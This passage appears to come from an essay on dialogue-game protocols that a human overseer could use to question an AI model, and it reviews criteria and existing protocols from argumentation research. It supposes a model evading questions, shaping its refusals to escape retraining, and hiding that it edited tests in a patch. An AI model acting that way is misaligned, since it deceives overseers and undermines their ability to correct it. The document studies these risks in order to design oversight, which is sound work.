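Black and Hunter use a formal test of relevance to choose which premises a cooperative party should offer. A premise is relevant if it shares a basic proposition with the topic or with something already in a commitment store. The statement "If these are the original tests, they take four minutes to run" would count as relevant after a question about whether the tests are *original*, but it does not answer the question. The fact that a supplier will change its data format would not count as relevant to *correct* until someone states a rule that connects the two.

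Another language model could judge relevance better than this, though it might mistake a fluent evasion for a relevant reply. As a precaution, the overseer could treat every doubtful reply as a refusal and let the respondent try once more. This would add one turn for an honest model that had merely been unclear, and it would make an evasive model reply to the same question again, so that the overseer could compare the two replies.

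### Thirteen criteria

*Desiderata for dialogue-game protocols for agent interactions*, by McBurney and Parsons, proposes thirteen criteria for protocols of this kind. The criteria are hard to satisfy. McBurney and Parsons report that in 2002 they and Michael Wooldridge applied thirteen such criteria to several dialogue games and a standard language for software agents, and found that the games and the language all fell short to some degree.

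The seven rules do fairly well on nine of the criteria. They have a stated purpose, and each party may pursue its own aims within it. Any model that can reply in the required form may take part. A legal reply is always available, so the parties cannot get stuck. The fixed number of moves ends every review and limits disruptive repetition, although a respondent could still wear the overseer down with very long answers. The parties may change their minds. The rules are few, and they need little computation apart from turning prose into separate statements.

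The other four criteria are more difficult:

- Fairness requires a protocol to treat the parties equally or to state openly where it does not. These rules favour the overseer throughout, so she should say so at the start.
- Transparency requires the parties to know the rules and their real consequences in advance. If the team reports refusals to the developer, who may retrain the model, then the model should know this. It might adjust its refusals to look harmless, as an earlier calculation showed. It still seems better to tell it, because a rule that depends on the model's ignorance will fail when the model finds out. Only the random picks need to stay secret.
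- Soundness of argumentation requires a protocol to follow a specific theory of argument, at least at first. The seven rules do not name one, so two overseers could disagree about whether the same answers support the claim. McBurney and Parsons would also let the participants change the rules along the way. An overseer should not give the model that power.
- Externalization requires a protocol to refer only to behaviour that others can verify. The seven rules meet this criterion, since none of them requires the model to believe what it says.

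McBurney and Parsons also do not require participants to reason well, partly because a clever enough agent can fake any state of mind. That suits an overseer, but none of the thirteen criteria concerns whether the accepted claims are true, so a protocol could satisfy them all and still accept every consistent lie. In the seven rules, only the random checks deal with such lies, and no criterion requires those checks.

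### Protocols that people have built

*Explanation–Question–Response dialogue* (Castagna, McBurney and Parsons, 2024) gives a complete formal protocol that resembles these rules in several ways. One party, the explainer, states an explanation, and the other, the questioner, must begin by questioning or denying it. If questioned, the explainer must answer or admit that it doesn't know, and that admission counts as a concession. The explainer has the burden of proof. It loses if it concedes the last point and leaves, and wins if the questioner does so. If either party rejects the last point instead of conceding it, the result is a draw.

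Castagna and colleagues prove that the explainer wins or draws exactly when its explanation belongs to an admissible set of arguments, in Dung's sense. They also argue that every winning explanation is exhaustive, because the explainer has replied to each question, doubt or objection the other party raised. The model's account of its patch could therefore count as exhaustive even if the overseer never thought to ask about the tests. The protocol also assumes that the parties agree beforehand on the state of the world, but the overseer and the model may not.

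An earlier chatbot, EQRbot, explains a clinical support system's treatment recommendations to patients. Castagna and colleagues suggest building the full protocol into EQRbot and leave tests with users to future work.

Shaheen and colleagues built the inquiry game for medical experts as a prototype web application and tested it in a small formative study, meaning one intended to guide further development. They report that it met the experts' needs for collaboration. Participants can ask for an explanation of a claim they accept, a justification of one they doubt, or the meaning of a term. A participant who doubts another's diagnosis must ask for a justification before asserting a rule against it, which makes the discussion longer but records more of the reasoning.

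The first speaker in this game must present the facts, a conclusion, recommendations and any concerns, in that order. An overseer could copy this rule and require the model to list its concerns before she asks anything. The model could leave out the edited tests without saying anything false, so the rule should also require it to confirm that the list is complete. The game has no move for declining a question, since it assumes that participants can always explain and clarify what they say. The study does not show how the game would work with a respondent that refuses.

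*A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) bases its protocol on an analysis of 398 explanation dialogues from journalists' interviews, chatbot conversations, question sessions on Reddit and Supreme Court transcripts. People often moved from explanation into argument and back, so the protocol allows for both. The researchers then tested it on 101 dialogues between 14 participants and a software agent, and found that it matched the conversations closely.

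They left out rules for commitments because they could not observe commitments in their data. Ordinary explanations evidently show little of what each participant has committed to, so an overseer who wants a commitment store will need software to maintain it.
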